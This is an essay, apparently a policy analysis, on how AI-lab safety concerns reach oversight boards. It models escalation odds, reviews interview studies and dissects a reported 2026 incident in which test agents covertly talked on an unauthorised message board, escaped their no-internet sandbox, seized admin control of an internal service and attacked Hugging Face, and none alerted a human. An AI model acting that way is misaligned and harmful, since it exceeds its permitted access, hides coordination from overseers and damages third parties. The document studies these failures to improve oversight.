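| 1 | 3 | 67% | 13% |
| 0 | 3 | 84% | 16% |

Requiring two votes to block a model instead of three raises the share of dangerous models caught by 7 percentage points, but triples the share of safe models blocked. Removing one person from the reporting chain catches more dangerous models than this rule change does and blocks far fewer safe ones. No voting rule can catch more than 51% of dangerous models as long as the board never hears about the rest.

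The voting rule matters more when concerns reach the board reliably. If every concern reached the board, requiring two votes instead of three would let it catch another 13 percentage points of the dangerous models, almost twice the gain with the long reporting chain.

The three people may not decide independently, because managers in the same department often share a deadline and an opinion of what counts as serious. If all three always agreed, the concern would reach the board 80% of the time, and the board would stop 67% of dangerous models.

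A concern can also weaken as managers summarize it for the board. An engineer's "this model hides what it is doing" might become "some open questions about monitoring" by the third summary. If this lowered each board member's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the board would stop 35% of dangerous models instead of 43%. Forwarding the engineer's original message with the managers' comments would avoid much of this loss.

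### Mandatory triggers and managers' discretion

A mandatory trigger sends a case to the board whether or not anyone thinks it is serious, while discretionary referral lets a manager decide whether to send it. Microsoft's rule on sensitive uses is mostly mandatory, because staff must report any planned system that meets the criteria, but someone still has to judge whether a system could, for example, cause psychological injury.

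The main argument for letting managers decide what to refer to the board is that nobody can list every danger in advance. A manager can refer a problem that no rule describes, and can keep trivial cases from reaching the board. The argument against it is that the manager making the decision is often the one who will miss a deadline if the board takes up the problem.

Mandatory triggers for board review can fail if a company defines them too narrowly or avoids running the test that would set one off. They can also overload a board, which would then check each case less carefully, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of a principal who supervises too many agents.

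A company can use both a mandatory trigger and staff referrals. Suppose the trigger catches 90% of dangerous models and the board stops 84% of those, or 75% of the total. If staff can refer the remaining models through the same chain of three people, the total rises to 80%. Referrals add little here because the trigger already catches most dangerous models, but they would add more if a new kind of danger made the trigger less reliable.

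The broadest mandatory trigger for board review is a rule that the board must approve every release. Even under that rule, the board may approve a dangerous model if an engineer's concern about it never reaches them.

### What ethics staff say about their own authority

The 0.8 in these calculations is invented, and no company publishes the real figure. Interviews with employees give some idea of where concerns stall before reaching the board.

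*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on semi-structured interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Participants said their companies often acted on ethical problems only under outside pressure, such as bad press. They also said that unclear roles left some work with no team responsible for it, and that company incentives often rewarded other things.

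For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers, focusing on people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They described three main obstacles: companies prioritised launches over ethics, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Raising a problem was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

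A route to the board that depends on one sympathetic manager disappears when that manager changes teams, so the rules should name a position instead of relying on a relationship. A mandatory trigger for board review would also help staff whose concerns don't fit the company's usual metrics, since they wouldn't first have to convince others that the concern is a priority.

Interviews are good evidence of why people stay silent, because an employee who believes that speaking up would end their career will keep quiet whether or not they are right. Interviews are weaker evidence of how often concerns fail to reach a decision-maker. The samples are small, people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk, and an employee may never learn that a manager acted on their warning or had a good reason to reject it. Neither study tested whether giving ethics staff a veto over launches would have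 changed the results.

A company could measure what share of concerns reach its board by logging each concern, everyone who received it and what they decided. It could also send test concerns through the same channels and count how many arrive. Without such a log, the nearest substitute is an investigation after something has gone wrong.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's own account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face contains an unusually detailed record of early warnings. The agents involved were supposed to be working separately, without internet access, on tests of their hacking ability. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and its first public statement.

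| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to one of the tests; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
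| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in. The team had seen two important signs of trouble, but it is unclear whom it told. On 27 June the responders also noticed that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Staff had therefore noticed the same warning sign at least twice, and the leaders had not learned of it.

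The decision on 27 June was more a failure of judgment than of communication, because the alert reached people who could advise on stopping the test, and they investigated it. The test was supposed to make models attack software, so aggressive behaviour may have looked normal, which makes their advice easier to understand. A mandatory pause whenever agents communicated without permission could have helped, because it would not have depended on the on-call staff's judgment.

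By 7 July OpenAI had found a serious compromise of its own systems, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents had internet access again. The published account of the restart doesn't name anyone who approved it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that these rights were not clear enough in July.

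OpenAI describes its mistake more firmly in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) than in the technical report published with it. In the former, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, where the technical report says "could have". It also concedes there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

#### When the directors found out

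The public record doesn't show when the SSC first heard about the problem. In its disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls, and it later added that the committee was overseeing the company's review. So the SSC was involved by then, but it may have learned of the problem that week or much earlier.

Not For Private Gain, which campaigns against the restructuring, wrote in September that it did not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures.

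The SSC's powers cover model development as well as releases, so lack of authority may not have been the problem. But the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring the committee to review only planned releases would not have covered it. The framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 has a similar gap, since it mostly covers models deployed outside the company.

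If OpenAI had required the SSC's approval to resume tests after a serious compromise, the committee would have had a clear decision to make on 6 or 7 July. Its members might still have agreed to the restart if management had told them the repairs were complete. They would have needed to know about the late-May sighting, and someone would have had to connect it with the July compromise.

Outside investigators didn't resolve these questions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to OpenAI about the incident that they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the late-May sighting. He also asked who had classified the models' risk level and when, and how many times in the past year a model had exceeded its limits without OpenAI telling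 anyone. In a similar letter to Anthropic, he listed the company's rules for escalating incidents to leadership among the questions still unanswered.

OpenAI took the affected service offline after the second alert and resumed testing two days later, so Casar's claim that the company let its tests continue after both alerts is slightly too simple.

#### Two employees who wrote to executives

Other warnings did reach executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the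 employees said that no new security measures followed.

The concern arrived, but the recipients put the schedule first, so a shorter chain wouldn't have helped here. OpenAI gives the SSC authority because management may do this. The news reports don't show whether anyone passed the emails to the committee. A rule could have required it, for example one under which directors receive any written safety concern that executives reject, with the executives' reasons.

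*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports OpenAI's reply that it takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most daily security decisions. If a reporting channel ends with the executives who set the schedule, those executives decide what happens to each concern.

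The employees seem to have identified a real gap. OpenAI later acknowledged that its tools for monitoring models' written reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the attack. When it replayed the events with its current monitors, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved at the time, because OpenAI had improved its techniques with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

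### A rule that pauses first

Since the incident, OpenAI has added automatic alerts to its monitors, which notify researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the first alert at 12:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, several serious intrusions into its own systems happened between those times. If the first alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have called for a pause soon after 12:30.

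The rule is a mandatory trigger for engineers, but as OpenAI describes it, the alerts don't go to directors. That makes sense for the first half hour, since part-time directors can't supervise a test at night. The company could notify the SSC the next day and, in the most serious cases, require its consent before restarting the test. OpenAI is developing severity levels that will determine which behaviour staff must escalate, and it could use the highest level as the trigger for requiring consent.

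AI agents may also see a problem before staff do. Some agents in the July attack declined to take part because they judged it unethical or unauthorised. But according to Casar's summary of the investigations, none of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board alerted a human. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. Reporting other agents' misconduct would be a further step, and a company would need a reporting channel that those agents couldn't tamper with.

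### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

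OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details.

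The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

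More details emerged at the end of October, when Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

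Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about handling information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details about former employees, but without those details, outsiders have little reason to accept its account over theirs.

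#### Did the dismissals discourage dissent?

In an open letter on 8 October, the three wrote that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

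The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from people in a dispute with their former employer, who are describing the feelings of colleagues they no longer work with. A fall in internal complaints wouldn't settle the matter either, since staff could be afraid to complain or have less to complain about.

The dismissals could discourage staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid any contact with outside evaluators, even contact the company allows. In the earlier illustration, if each person's chance of passing on a concern fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the board would stop 29% of dangerous models instead of 43%. That loss is about twice the gain from letting two votes block a model instead of three.

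The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The SSC could itself interview safety staff in confidence, without their managers, and ask whether they had kept any concerns to themselves since October. It could also have OpenAI publish examples of permitted and forbidden contact with outside evaluators, so that staff would know what they could safely say.
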